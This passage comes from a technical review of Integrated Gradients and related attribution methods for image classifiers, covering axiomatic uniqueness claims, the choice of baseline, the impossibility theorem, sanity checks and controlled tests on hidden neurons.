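| a₁ rises first | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a₂ rises first | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If a₁ is a "wheel" neuron and a₂ is a "road" neuron, a researcher could report that the "wheel" neuron supplies none, half or all of the "car" logit, and each report would pass the completeness test.

Symmetry supports an equal split when the activations are equal, but it does not determine the split when they differ. For F = min(a₁, a₂) with activations of 1 and 3, the first activation is smaller all along the straight path, so IG attributes the whole output to the first neuron, whereas Shapley values attribute 0.5 to each neuron. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these results seems somewhat subjective.

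### The uniqueness claim

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" argues for IG by first claiming that only path methods, which add up gradients along some path from the baseline to the input, satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. It then claims that IG is the only path method that also preserves symmetry.

The first claim relies on a theorem that Eric Friedman proved in 2004 about sharing the cost of a project among its users. In that setting, more demand never lowers the total cost, and nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that neither condition holds for neural networks. A logit can fall as an activation rises, so negative attributions must be allowed. But once negative attributions are allowed, the four axioms also admit paths on which a variable overshoots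 its final value and comes back, which Friedman's theorem doesn't cover.

Such paths can make an activation look like evidence against the class even though raising it never lowers the output. Suppose again that F = a₁ × a₂ and both activations end at 1. First a₁ rises to 2, then a₂ rises to 1, and finally a₁ falls back to 1. The attributions add up to 1, but a₁ gets −1 and a₂ gets 2.

Lundstrom and colleagues rule this out with another axiom, non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as the variables move from the baseline towards their actual values, no attribution may be negative. They prove that the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over monotone paths, along which each variable moves in only one direction. The proof covers smooth functions, and they extend it to networks with ReLUs under further conditions.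 This repairs the first claim, but every row of the table above comes from a monotone path, and Shapley values are an average over such paths, so the repaired theorem does not determine which of them to use.

The second claim also needed correcting, because symmetry only restricts variables with equal values and equal baselines. A path can make each variable's timing depend on its own final value. In the example with min(a₁, a₂), the path could be a₁ = t and a₂ = 3t³ as t goes from 0 to 1. This rule preserves symmetry because it treats equal variables equally. But a₂ is now the smaller activation until both reach 0.58, so the attributions to a₁ and a₂ are 0.42 and 0.58 instead of 1 and 0.

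*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) closes this gap with affine scale invariance, which requires that a variable's attribution stay the same when its units or zero point change. The timing rule violates this requirement because, in units three times as large, a₂ would end at 1 and move exactly like a₁. Among methods that use a single monotone path, only IG satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

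Shapley values also satisfy both, but they average over many paths, so this result doesn't exclude them. Another of the four characterizations excludes them by adding an axiom called proportionality. Roughly, if the output depends only on the sum of the variables and the baseline is zero, each variable's share must be proportional to its value. Whether that is fair is a matter of judgement. IG is the unique method for anyone who accepts one of these sets of axioms, which is a weaker claim than the 2017 one.

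*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods that satisfy the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. If IG and Shapley values both rank a "wheel" neuron highly, their agreement may therefore partly reflect the axioms they share.

For hidden neurons, the guarantee also depends on which version of IG a researcher uses. A straight path in activation space is monotone, but conductance moves the pixels in a straight line, and as Lundstrom and colleagues note, a hidden neuron's activation may then rise and fall. Conductance can therefore produce misleading negative values like the −1 above. It is still informative in practice. When Lundstrom and colleagues removed neurons from an early block of ResNet-152 in descending order of average conductance, accuracy collapsed quickly. Removing them in ascending order generally preserved accuracy better than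 random removal. In a layer close to the output, the order made little difference to overall accuracy.

### Changing coordinates

Some interpretability researchers defend the straight path with a different argument. We can describe two activations by a₁ and a₂, or equally well by their sum and difference. They argue that a good method should give sensible results in either description.

Suppose two activations, a₁ and a₂, both go from 0 to 1. Their difference is 0 at the start and end, so it should get no credit. On the straight path it gets none, because it stays at 0 throughout. If a₁ rises first, the difference goes up to 1 and back down to 0, accumulating gradients along the way. For the output a₁² − a₂², which equals the sum times the difference, the difference then gets −1 and the sum gets +1. If we add to the earlier axioms the requirement that all the credit go to the direction from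 the starting activations to the final ones, only the straight path satisfies them all. Conductance usually fails this requirement because its path through activation space is curved.

The argument starts from Friedman's theorem, so it needs the same correction as the original claim. It is also most convincing for a layer with no special set of coordinates. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which is a reason to treat neurons as more than an arbitrary choice of axes.

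Another objection is that the requirement makes the answer for a single picture trivial. The direction that mattered is always the one in which that picture's activations point, so every picture would have its own "feature". Defenders reply that researchers should look for directions the network reuses across many pictures. To find these, they combine attributions by taking the square root of the average squared value, so that positive and negative values don't cancel. But the combined scores no longer satisfy completeness.

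Other critics doubt that completeness is worth having, and see no reason why gradients near a baseline should help explain what happens at the actual activations. Defenders usually reply that attributions have no meaningful scale unless they add up to something. That seems too strong, since the drop in a logit after ablation is easy to interpret even though the drops for different neurons don't add up to the logit.

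### What each baseline compares

Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 for "car" and an activation of 2. Its attribution is 2 with a baseline of 0 and −1 with a baseline of 3. Both are correct, because the neuron raises the "car" score by 2 compared with an activation of 0 and lowers it by 1 compared with an activation of 3.

With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients measures what the neuron adds compared with being switched off. This is a natural comparison after a ReLU, where zero usually means that the neuron hasn't detected its pattern.

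Using the neuron's mean activation as the baseline compares the image with a typical picture, so a neuron can have a positive attribution even when it is inactive. Suppose a "beak" neuron has a mean activation of 1 and a weight of −0.5 for "car". On a photograph of a car, its activation is 0. Its attribution is then 0 from a zero baseline but +0.5 from the mean, because the missing beak makes "car" more likely than it is on an average picture.

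A black baseline image may itself activate a neuron. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, show that an object detector outputs boxes and class scores even for a black image. They still prefer this baseline because zero is the natural reference for pixel values, and they treat the network's response to it as the baseline for the output. For a hidden neuron, the attribution then explains the difference between the neuron's activation on the input image and its activation on the black one.

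Setting one layer to its baseline doesn't always put the next layer at its own baseline. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 on half of the pictures and 4 on the other half, and a neuron in the next layer computes max(a − 2, 0), where a is the first neuron's activation. The second neuron's average is 1, but if we set the first neuron to its average of 2, the second outputs 0. Attributions that use the mean as the baseline can therefore add up to different totals in the two layers. Zero baselines have the same problem, because a layer's constants can produce activity even when all its inputs are zero.

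Expected Gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, averages IG over many baselines, typically training images. The attributions then add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines. For neurons that feed the final linear layer, this is the same as using their mean activation as the baseline.

Averaging still leaves a choice, because someone has to pick the baseline images. A "wheel" neuron might contribute a lot to "car" when the baselines are pictures of animals, but almost nothing when they are pictures of trucks and buses. An average can also hide attributions with opposite signs. If half of the baselines give the neuron an activation of 0 and half give it 3, the attributions of 2 and −1 in the first example average to 0.5.

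In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and recommend that researchers report those assumptions with their results.

### Saturation and noise along the path

IG was meant to solve saturation, but saturation can also cause problems along the integration path. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) describes how the output often changes quickly near the baseline and then levels off. Suppose the "car" logit reaches its final value in the first tenth of the path. With 20 steps, only two fall where the logit rises.

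Individual neurons can still contribute where the total is flat. On the flat stretch, a "wheel" neuron might have a gradient of 0.5 and a "road" neuron a gradient of −0.5. If both activations rise by 4 there, the neurons get attributions of +2 and −2. These cancel, so the logit doesn't change and the attributions remain complete, but the two neurons' scores now depend heavily on a stretch where the prediction is already settled.

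Integrated Decision Gradients, which Walker and colleagues introduced in 2024, concentrates on the part of the path where the output changes. It multiplies each gradient by the rate at which the output is changing at that point, so flat stretches contribute nothing. The scores no longer satisfy completeness, because they add up to the integral of the squared rate of change. They add up to 4 if the output rises steadily from 0 to 2 over the whole path, and to 8 if it makes the same rise steadily over the first half and then stays flat. The scores can still rank neurons on one picture, but averaging them over pictures would require some rescaling. The method also discards cases where two neurons really do push the output in opposite directions on a flat stretch.

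Deep networks have a second problem, shattered gradients, where the gradient fluctuates sharply between nearby inputs. Suppose a neuron's gradients at four points along the path are 5, −4, 6 and −3, which average 1. Sampling only the first and third would give 5.5. More steps reduce this error, but the completeness test may not reveal it, because an opposite error for another neuron could cancel it in the sum.

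Even an exact integral can be unstable. For F = max(a₁, a₂), IG gives the whole output to the first neuron when the activations are 1 and 0.99, and to the second when they are 0.99 and 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that IG is undefined when the activations are equal, because the gradient doesn't exist anywhere along the path. Lundstrom and colleagues prove more generally that in networks with ReLUs or maximum functions, there may be no fixed limit on how much the attributions change relative to a small change in the picture. Neurons near the output should be less affected by noisy gradients because fewer layers separate them from the logit.

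Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) designed Guided IG to avoid noisy regions. At each step it mainly changes the variables with small gradients and leaves those with large gradients for later. The path still runs from the baseline to the picture, so the attributions are complete. But the path depends on the output being explained, so it may differ between "car" and "truck". A neuron's attribution to the output "car" minus "truck" may therefore not equal the difference between its attributions to "car" and to "truck". Guided IG also needs a baseline, and its intermediate pictures mix changed and unchanged pixels.

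### Path points unlike real pictures

A half-dimmed photograph is fairly realistic, but a blend of two photographs or an arbitrary mix of activations may be unlike anything the network processed in training. The network's gradients at such points may be poor evidence of how it handles real pictures. Manifold Integrated Gradients uses a generative model to keep the path among realistic images, so its attributions also depend on that model.

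FRInGe, the method by Martino and Tschiatschek, defines the baseline as a prediction instead of an image. This baseline is uniform, so each of 1,000 classes has a probability of 0.001. The method connects the actual prediction to the baseline by the shortest path under the Fisher–Rao distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. To find the path, it takes the square root of every probability, which turns each prediction into a point on a sphere. It then follows the shortest arc between the two points and squares the values to get probabilities. With two classes and a prediction of 0.90 for "car", the halfway point is about 0.72, compared with 0.70 on a straight line.

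The method then changes the picture in small steps so that the network's prediction roughly follows this route. It limits the size of each step and penalizes speckled changes, because tiny, unnatural patterns can alter a prediction. It then adds up the gradients of the class logit across these steps.

Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten existing methods on six ImageNet networks. On five of them, FRInGe had the best average score on a measure of how well the size of the attributions matches changes in the network's confidence as parts of the picture are restored. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.60 and IG scored 0.44. A method that gradually blurs the picture did better on plain insertion and deletion tests, which mainly assess the ranking of pixels. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest this is partly because the tests also use blurring. FRInGe was less sensitive than IG to small changes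 in the picture on two networks and more sensitive on four.

Following a path toward a uniform prediction replaces the choice of a baseline picture with other choices. The path may never reach a uniform prediction, and completeness holds only for the endpoint it does reach. Even when the prediction is uniform, the logits could all be 0 or all be 10, so the total to be divided depends on where the path ends. The endpoint also may not be an empty picture, since an ambiguous picture could produce a uniform prediction too. The tests were on pixels, so they don't show whether measuring hidden neurons along this path would improve the attribution check.

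### The impossibility theorem

The strictest limit on IG concerns what we can infer from an attribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers someone who sees only the attribution and must decide how the output behaves near the actual input. For example, they might have to decide whether the "car" logit would go up or down if a certain variable increased a little.

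The theorem assumes that the variable can take a range of values around its actual value, and that at least some of the baseline lies outside that range. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour under study with simple two-piece linear behaviour elsewhere, a condition that ReLU networks of moderate size meet. The attribution method must be complete and linear, which here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of the variables, each variable's attribution depends only on its own function. IG and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, both qualify.

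Under these conditions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is a rule's worst-case rate of correct answers across models in which the logit goes up, and sensitivity is its worst-case rate across models in which the logit goes down. If a rule's specificity is at least 80 percent, its sensitivity is at most 20 percent. Someone could do as well by guessing without the attribution.

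An example with one neuron shows why. Its activation is 2, the baseline is 0, and the output is one of three functions:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | Slope at 2 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1.5a | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | +1.5 | 3 |
| B: 5a − 7·ReLU(a − 1) | 0 | 5 | 3 | −2 | 3 |
| C: 3a − 6·ReLU(a − 1) | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

With a single variable, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 2 minus the output at 0. A and B therefore have the same attribution, although a slight increase in activation raises the output in A and lowers it in B. In C the attribution is zero, but the output is very sensitive to the neuron. A plain gradient distinguishes all three, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always detects such sensitivity if the changes are small enough.

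This is a worst-case result, so IG may still be informative about some trained networks. But errors are also frequent on average in a very simple family of curves, where the sign of any complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25 and 50 percent of the time. In experiments on eight datasets, IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in nearly all cases. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was near chance. The image experiments tested attributions to single pixels, which have little effect on most predictions, so the methods might do better on hidden neurons.

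The theorem shows that completeness and linearity don't make an attribution a reliable guide to local behaviour. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly summarize it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but IG satisfies both of these. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does prove that kind of result, showing that no ranking of strongly correlated variables can be faithful, stable and complete. Its proof relies on there being equally good models that disagree, so it matters more for whether a ranking would survive retraining than for a check on one fixed classifier.

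### Whether the theorem applies to hidden neurons

The theorem is about a model's inputs, but the layers after a hidden neuron form a model whose inputs are activations. If several layers with ReLUs follow, that model can be rich enough for the theorem to apply to IG on a straight activation path, which is complete and linear. The theorem's conclusion also holds for conductance, because when the output depends on a neuron as in A, B or C, the conductance is still the output at the end minus the output at the start, whatever path the activation takes.

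A positive attribution for a "wheel" neuron doesn't prove that more activation would raise the "car" logit. In B, the neuron adds 3 points compared with zero activation, yet the logit would be higher if the neuron were less active. The claim that the neuron contributes to the class therefore holds only relative to a stated baseline and path. An attribution near zero also doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the neuron, and C is a counterexample.

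The richness assumption fails at the final linear layer, because the logit is a linear function of each activation and can't bend as in B or C. Dividing a neuron's attribution by the change in its activation from the baseline therefore gives its weight. For example, if a neuron's activation has gone from 0 to 2 and its attribution is 3, its weight is 1.5, and any further change in its activation will change the logit by 1.5 times as much. This doesn't work for a neuron whose activation equals its baseline, since its attribution is zero whatever its weight, but the researcher can look up the weight in the network. These results don't apply to class probabilities, which are not linear in the activations.

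For earlier layers, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing local behaviour directly by running the model many times. For ten pixels and a limit on how steeply the model's output can change, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 percent of the cases where the output is sensitive, without false alarms. Testing a single hidden neuron takes far fewer runs. A researcher can set its activation to a few dozen values, keep the rest of its layer fixed, and record the "car" logit each time. The curve would show whether the neuron behaves like A, B or C on that picture, though it could still be flat if another neuron can take over.

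## Controlled tests of gradient-based attribution

The impossibility theorem describes the worst case, so experiments are needed to show how IG behaves on particular networks. The most informative are controlled experiments, in which researchers either change the network, picture or baseline in a known way and check whether the attributions respond as they should, or build a task whose right answer is known in advance. Nearly all of these experiments tested attributions to pixels, and their results apply to hidden neurons only where the same mechanism is at work.

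### Randomising weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that an explanation of a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input. At each stage they compared the new attribution maps with the original ones.

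For IG, the result depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and similarity measures that ignore the sign of the attributions stayed high. With the signs included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels, which could only memorise which picture had which label. On handwritten digits, IG maps from such a network still traced the digit. With a black baseline, the maps can only highlight the digit, because IG multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which is zero for every black background pixel.

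An invented example with four pixels shows how this factor can hide a complete change in the gradients:

| Pixel | Brightness | Average gradient, trained | Attribution, trained | Average gradient, randomised | Attribution, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Tyre | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | −0.4 | −0.08 |
| Door | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.32 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Headlight | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

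If we ignore the signs, both networks rank the pixels in the same order, by brightness. But the tyre and the door have switched between supporting and opposing the class.

The same thing can happen with hidden neurons, where the factor is the neuron's activation minus its baseline. Suppose two neurons with activations of 4 and 0.5 feed the final linear layer, and we draw their weights at random between −1 and 1. The more active neuron will have the larger attribution in absolute terms 94 percent of the time, although the weights are meaningless. This is another reason to keep the signs and to compare neurons that are about equally active.

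Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) see the same fact as a flaw in the test. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, they show that randomising a network from the top leaves the lower layers' activations unchanged, and that highly active channels will probably still contribute strongly to the new output. A correct explanation of the randomised network should therefore somewhat resemble the old one. They also show that maps of pure noise do very well on the test, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. They conclude that the test can't rank attribution methods, and note that its rankings differ from those of tests that measure the effect of removing pixels.

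Both papers can be right. Adebayo and colleagues showed that looking at an IG map is a poor way to tell whether it reflects the network's weights, while Binder and colleagues showed that similarity between two maps doesn't prove that the method ignores the weights.

The test is easy to adapt to labelled neurons. A researcher would randomise only the layers after the "wheel" neuron, which leaves the neuron's concept score unchanged, and then recompute its signed attribution to "car" over many photographs. If the new attributions still matched the old ones, including their signs, the code would probably contain a mistake.

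### Shifting and perturbing the picture

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers of handwritten digits. One received pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other received the same pictures with 1 subtracted from every pixel. They adjusted the biases in the second network's first layer to cancel the shift, so the two networks had the same weights and outputs.

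Integrated Gradients gave both networks the same attributions when the baseline was a black image, but not when it was an image of zeros. Suppose the output is 2x, where x is the value of a pixel, and x is 0.8. With a baseline of 0, the pixel's attribution is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Shifting the input by −1 changes the pixel's value to −0.2 and the output to 2x + 2. A baseline of 0 now means white and gives an attribution of 2 × (−0.2) = −0.4, while a black baseline of −1 gives 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 again.

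This problem can easily arise in practice, because many ImageNet classifiers first subtract the average colour from every picture, which makes an image of zeros grey. Conductance has the same problem because it starts from a baseline picture. A straight path through activation space avoids it, because the adjusted constants leave every hidden neuron's activation unchanged.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for tiny changes to a picture that alter the explanation as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They found such changes for plain gradients, DeepLIFT and IG, although IG was the most robust of the three. Even when they moved every pixel up or down at random by 8 on a scale of 255, the 1,000 most important pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30 percent on average for all three methods.

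These were pixel attributions. A neuron's attribution averaged over a class should be steadier, because random changes that raise it on one photograph and lower it on the next largely cancel, though deliberate changes may not. In the final linear layer the gradients are constant, so a neuron's attribution can change only if its activation does. An attack on a "wheel" neuron there would have to change that activation, which would also affect the neuron's concept score on the altered pictures.

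### Networks altered to mislead

Researchers have also altered networks instead of images. According to Sarpong and Commey, it is well documented that these changes can produce arbitrary attribution maps while barely affecting predictions. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, describe a case in which researchers changed how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs so that its explanations hid features it relied on for real inputs. The explanations came from LIME and SHAP, which evaluate a model on artificially altered inputs.

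IG is open to the same kind of deception because most points on its path are also unlike real pictures. An altered network can still pass the completeness test. The attribution check is therefore weak evidence about a classifier whose supplier has a motive to hide something. Trying several baselines makes deception harder, as does testing the network on real photographs with and without the concept.

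### Training networks for stable explanations

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) changed how the network learns rather than the attribution method. For a single-layer network, they prove a limit on how much IG can change when the image changes slightly. The limit grows with the slope and curvature of the activation function, the size of the weights and the distance from the baseline. The proof assumes a smooth activation function, so it doesn't cover the kink in a ReLU.

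Each network had three versions. The first had ordinary training, and the second had adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to cause mistakes. The third combined adversarial training with a filter that blurs the activation maps after an early layer. The test used 1,000 pictures from each dataset that all three versions classified correctly.

Instability in this table is the change in the IG map relative to the change in the logits, so lower is better. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small photographs, and ImageNette is an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet.

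| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST: accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST: instability | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10: instability | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette: accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette: instability | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

Blurring made IG more stable than adversarial training alone did, but on these figures IG was most stable with ordinary training on every dataset. (The paper also gives 4.16 for the blurred CIFAR-10 network, which would make it the most stable of the three.) Measured instead by the similarity of maps before and after adding noise to the picture, IG was least stable with ordinary training and most stable with blurring.

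Part of this conflict may come from how instability is defined. Suppose noise changes an ordinary network's map by 0.2 and its logits by 0.1, a ratio of 2. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 0.1 and 0.02, the map is steadier but the ratio rises to 5.

Bhusal and colleagues also showed maps to 65 graduate students, 58 percent of whom found those from the blurred networks the easiest to understand. The maps showed plain gradients rather than IG. People can also prefer a tidy map that is wrong. The method can't help with the attribution check on an existing classifier, because it requires retraining, and the retrained network may use its "wheel" neuron differently. The experiments didn't measure attributions to hidden neurons.

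### How much the baseline changes the score

We can measure the effect of IG's baseline with two tests of pixel rankings. A deletion test removes pixels from the picture, starting with the highest attributions, and measures how fast the network's confidence in the class falls. An insertion test adds the pixels in the same order to an empty or blurred picture. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score gives a single number, which is higher for better rankings.

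Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, used this number to compare three baselines on ResNet-18 with 500 ImageNet pictures. They propose a rival to IG that introduces the picture's broad structure first and fine detail later. Their comparison also includes Guided IG, which delays changes to variables with large gradients.

| Baseline | IG | Guided IG | Spectral IG |
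|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.1564 | 0.2540 | 0.3453 |
| Average colour | 0.2720 | 0.3320 | 0.3247 |
| Blurred picture | 0.3036 | 0.2884 | 0.3138 |

IG's score nearly doubles between the first row and the last. Kim and colleagues conclude that their method is less sensitive to the baseline, and the figures support this. But much of its advantage over IG depends on the zero baseline. The gap is 0.19 with zero and only 0.01 with a blurred picture, and Guided IG scores best with the average colour. Their main comparison of IG and Spectral IG, across nine combinations of network and dataset, uses the zero baseline.

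IG scored higher than gradient times input in all nine of those combinations, for example 0.159 against 0.104 on ResNet-18 with ImageNet. The result was the opposite for hidden neurons in GoogLeNet, where activation times gradient predicted the effect of removing a neuron better than conductance did. The tests examine different levels of the network, and they also differ in how much they change at once. Insertion and deletion change many pixels together, while the GoogLeNet test removed one neuron at a time.

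They also used class probabilities instead of logits as the target. Switching Spectral IG to logits lowered its score in all nine combinations, by 0.129 on average. They attribute this drop to saturation, but insertion and deletion tests measure confidence, so they favor attributions that explain confidence. The drop is therefore not a reason to abandon logits when measuring what a neuron adds to a logit.

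For hidden neurons, the baseline can reverse the outcome of an attribution check. Suppose a "wheel" neuron and a "fence" neuron feed the final linear layer, and both have an activation of 4 on a photograph of a car:

| Neuron | Weight for "car" | Average activation | Attribution from zero | Attribution from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wheel" | 0.5 | 3 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| "Fence" | 0.3 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

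The "wheel" neuron contributes more than the "fence" neuron when the baseline is zero, but less when the baseline is the average. As explained in the discussion of theory, attributions from the two baselines measure different things. A researcher who claims that the classifier makes special use of the "wheel" neuron for "car" should say whether the claim holds for both baselines.

### Baselines inside the tests

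Insertion and deletion tests need their own baseline, because something has to replace the missing pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ran deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods, using ResNet-50 and over 2,000 ImageNet pictures. They replaced the missing pixels with black, average colours, noise, shuffled patches and other fillings. The ranking of the methods changed so much with the filling that a researcher could choose a filling that made a favoured method look good.

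The problem exists even for a linear model with two pixels. Pixel A has a value of 0.2 and a weight of 3, and pixel B has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 1. Turning A black lowers the output by 0.6 and turning B black lowers it by 0.9, so B matters more by this test. IG with a black baseline gives the same numbers. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the output changes by an average of 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so A matters more, which agrees with the plain gradient.

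Picard and colleagues prove a general version of this. With zero as the replacement, IG, gradient times input, occlusion and RISE are all optimal for a linear model, and with added noise, plain gradients and SmoothGrad are. (Noise that is never negative raises the output for a positive weight, so the order that lowers it fastest would really start with the most negative weights. The best order still depends on the weights and not on the pixel values.)

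Insertion tests gave a more stable ranking than deletion tests, but probably for a bad reason. They begin with a picture made entirely of filler, and 80 percent of the score builds up while the picture is still unlike anything in the data, whereas in deletion tests that share builds up on fairly realistic pictures. A method can therefore do well at insertion by quickly making a strange picture look normal. None of the usual fillers both removed information and kept the pictures realistic, and the network often predicted a class with confidence from filler alone.

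One proposed test of pixel attributions uses an artificial picture that a computer adjusts until every neuron in the network's last hidden layer has an activation of zero. This picture could also serve as a baseline for neurons. In that layer, conductance from the picture would match Integrated Gradients from zero activations, because both start with every neuron at zero.

### Retraining after removal

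Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced an earlier method, ROAR (Remove and Retrain), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) to avoid the problem of unrealistic pictures. In every picture, including the training pictures, they replaced the pixels that had the highest attributions with an average colour. They then trained a new network from scratch and measured its accuracy. Because the training pictures also contain the filler colour, a loss of accuracy should mean that useful information is gone.

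On several large sets of photographs, IG and other common methods did no better than a random choice of pixels. But photographs are highly redundant. A network trained on pictures with 90 percent of their pixels removed at random could still classify over 60 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly.

ROAR has two weaknesses. First, the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. If an attribution method correctly finds all the wheels in a set of photographs, removing them leaves round grey patches, from which a new network can learn to recognise cars. Second, the new network may use features that the original ignored. If the original relied only on wheels, a retrained network could use windscreens and do just as well, and ROAR would wrongly score the wheels as unimportant. ROAR measures how much information the pixels hold for any network rather than what one particular classifier uses.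 Retraining after removing a "wheel" neuron would have the same drawback.

ROAD, a later test, keeps the original network and replaces the removed pixels with values estimated from the surrounding ones, to reduce the clues left by the shape of the removed area. Kim and colleagues reported ROAD scores for ResNet-18 of 0.108 for gradient times input, 0.151 for IG and 0.267 for Spectral IG. The order was the same on two other networks. IG used a black baseline throughout, so part of the difference between it and Spectral IG may again come from the baseline.

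### Suppressor variables

All the tests so far compare attributions with other imperfect evidence. Comparing attribution methods with each other doesn't show which is right, because they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Researchers can find out which explanation is wrong by designing a test whose correct answer they know in advance.

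One kind of planted answer uses a suppressor variable, which has no relationship with the class but helps the model cancel noise in another variable. Suppose a "wheel" neuron responds to wheels and also to glare, while a "glare" neuron responds only to glare. Glare is equally common in every class. The best use of the two neurons is to subtract one from the other:

"car" logit = "wheel" activation − "glare" activation

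For a photograph with a wheel signal of 1 and glare of 3, the "wheel" neuron's activation is 4 and the "glare" neuron's is 3. IG with a zero baseline gives them attributions of 4 and −3. The "glare" neuron gets a large negative attribution, although glare is not evidence for or against a car. For a photograph with the same glare but no wheels, the attributions are 3 and −3, so the "wheel" neuron still seems to contribute strongly to "car".

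Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) mathematically analyzed a classifier with two inputs in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. Most of the methods they examined give credit to the suppressor, which they consider an error because they require an important variable to be statistically related to the class. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2024) came closer to real images by hiding simple block shapes in noisy pictures, so they knew which pixels carried information about the class. Popular attribution methods often did no better than random scores or a simple edge detector.

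Whether credit for a suppressor is an error depends on what is being tested. The attribution check tests whether the classifier uses a neuron, so IG is correct to credit the "glare" neuron, whose removal would raise the logit by 3. But it would be wrong to conclude that glare makes a picture less likely to show a car. A researcher can catch this mistake by checking whether the neuron's average activation differs between classes.

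### Networks built by hand

A stricter test is to build the whole network by hand, so that what it uses is known. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) did this for molecules rather than images. They set every weight in 14 networks so that each network detects one chemical pattern, such as a particular chain of atoms. They found no misclassifications when they tested the networks on millions of real molecules. If an attribution method gives an atom outside the pattern more credit than an atom inside it, the method must be wrong.

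IG was the most successful of the seven methods. When applied to a network output that stays between 0 and 1, it ranked every atom in the pattern above every other atom, on every molecule tested, for 11 of the 14 networks. Gradient times input did this for none of them, because that output is saturated on real molecules.

IG ranked atoms wrongly on about 15 percent of molecules for one pattern and on two molecules for another. In one of those two, a carbon atom outside the pattern got more credit than a nitrogen group inside it. Dimming that carbon while leaving the rest of the molecule alone never changes the output. But IG dims all the atoms together, and along a short stretch of the path the pattern is only partly present and the network's output hasn't yet settled. The carbon slightly affects the output there, and IG includes that effect in the carbon's score.

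A formula with two neurons reproduces the effect:

F = min(ReLU(2w + r − 1), 1)

Let w be a "wheel" neuron and r a "road" neuron, each with an activation of 0 or 1 on real pictures. On these pictures the output equals w, whatever the value of r. Along the IG path, both activations rise together from 0 to 1, and the output starts to rise a third of the way along and reaches 1 after two thirds. On this stretch the gradient is 2 for w and 1 for r, so IG attributes 0.67 of the output to w and 0.33 to r. The attribution to r is zero under both ablation and Shapley values.

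The same mechanism could affect hidden neurons in an image classifier, since the straight activation path also scales all activations together. But real activations vary widely, and some fall near a decision threshold, where the "road" neuron's effect would matter. Varying one neuron while keeping the others fixed on several real photographs would show which case applies.

Matuszek and colleagues also built a second network for one of the patterns, with redundant signals between neighbouring atoms. It makes the same predictions on real molecules as the first network, but IG spreads credit over atoms that don't matter. This doesn't violate implementation invariance, because the two networks' outputs differ at the unrealistic points along IG's path. The researchers warn that their networks are unusual by design and can't show how often such failures occur after ordinary training.

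### Whether an explanation reproduces the output

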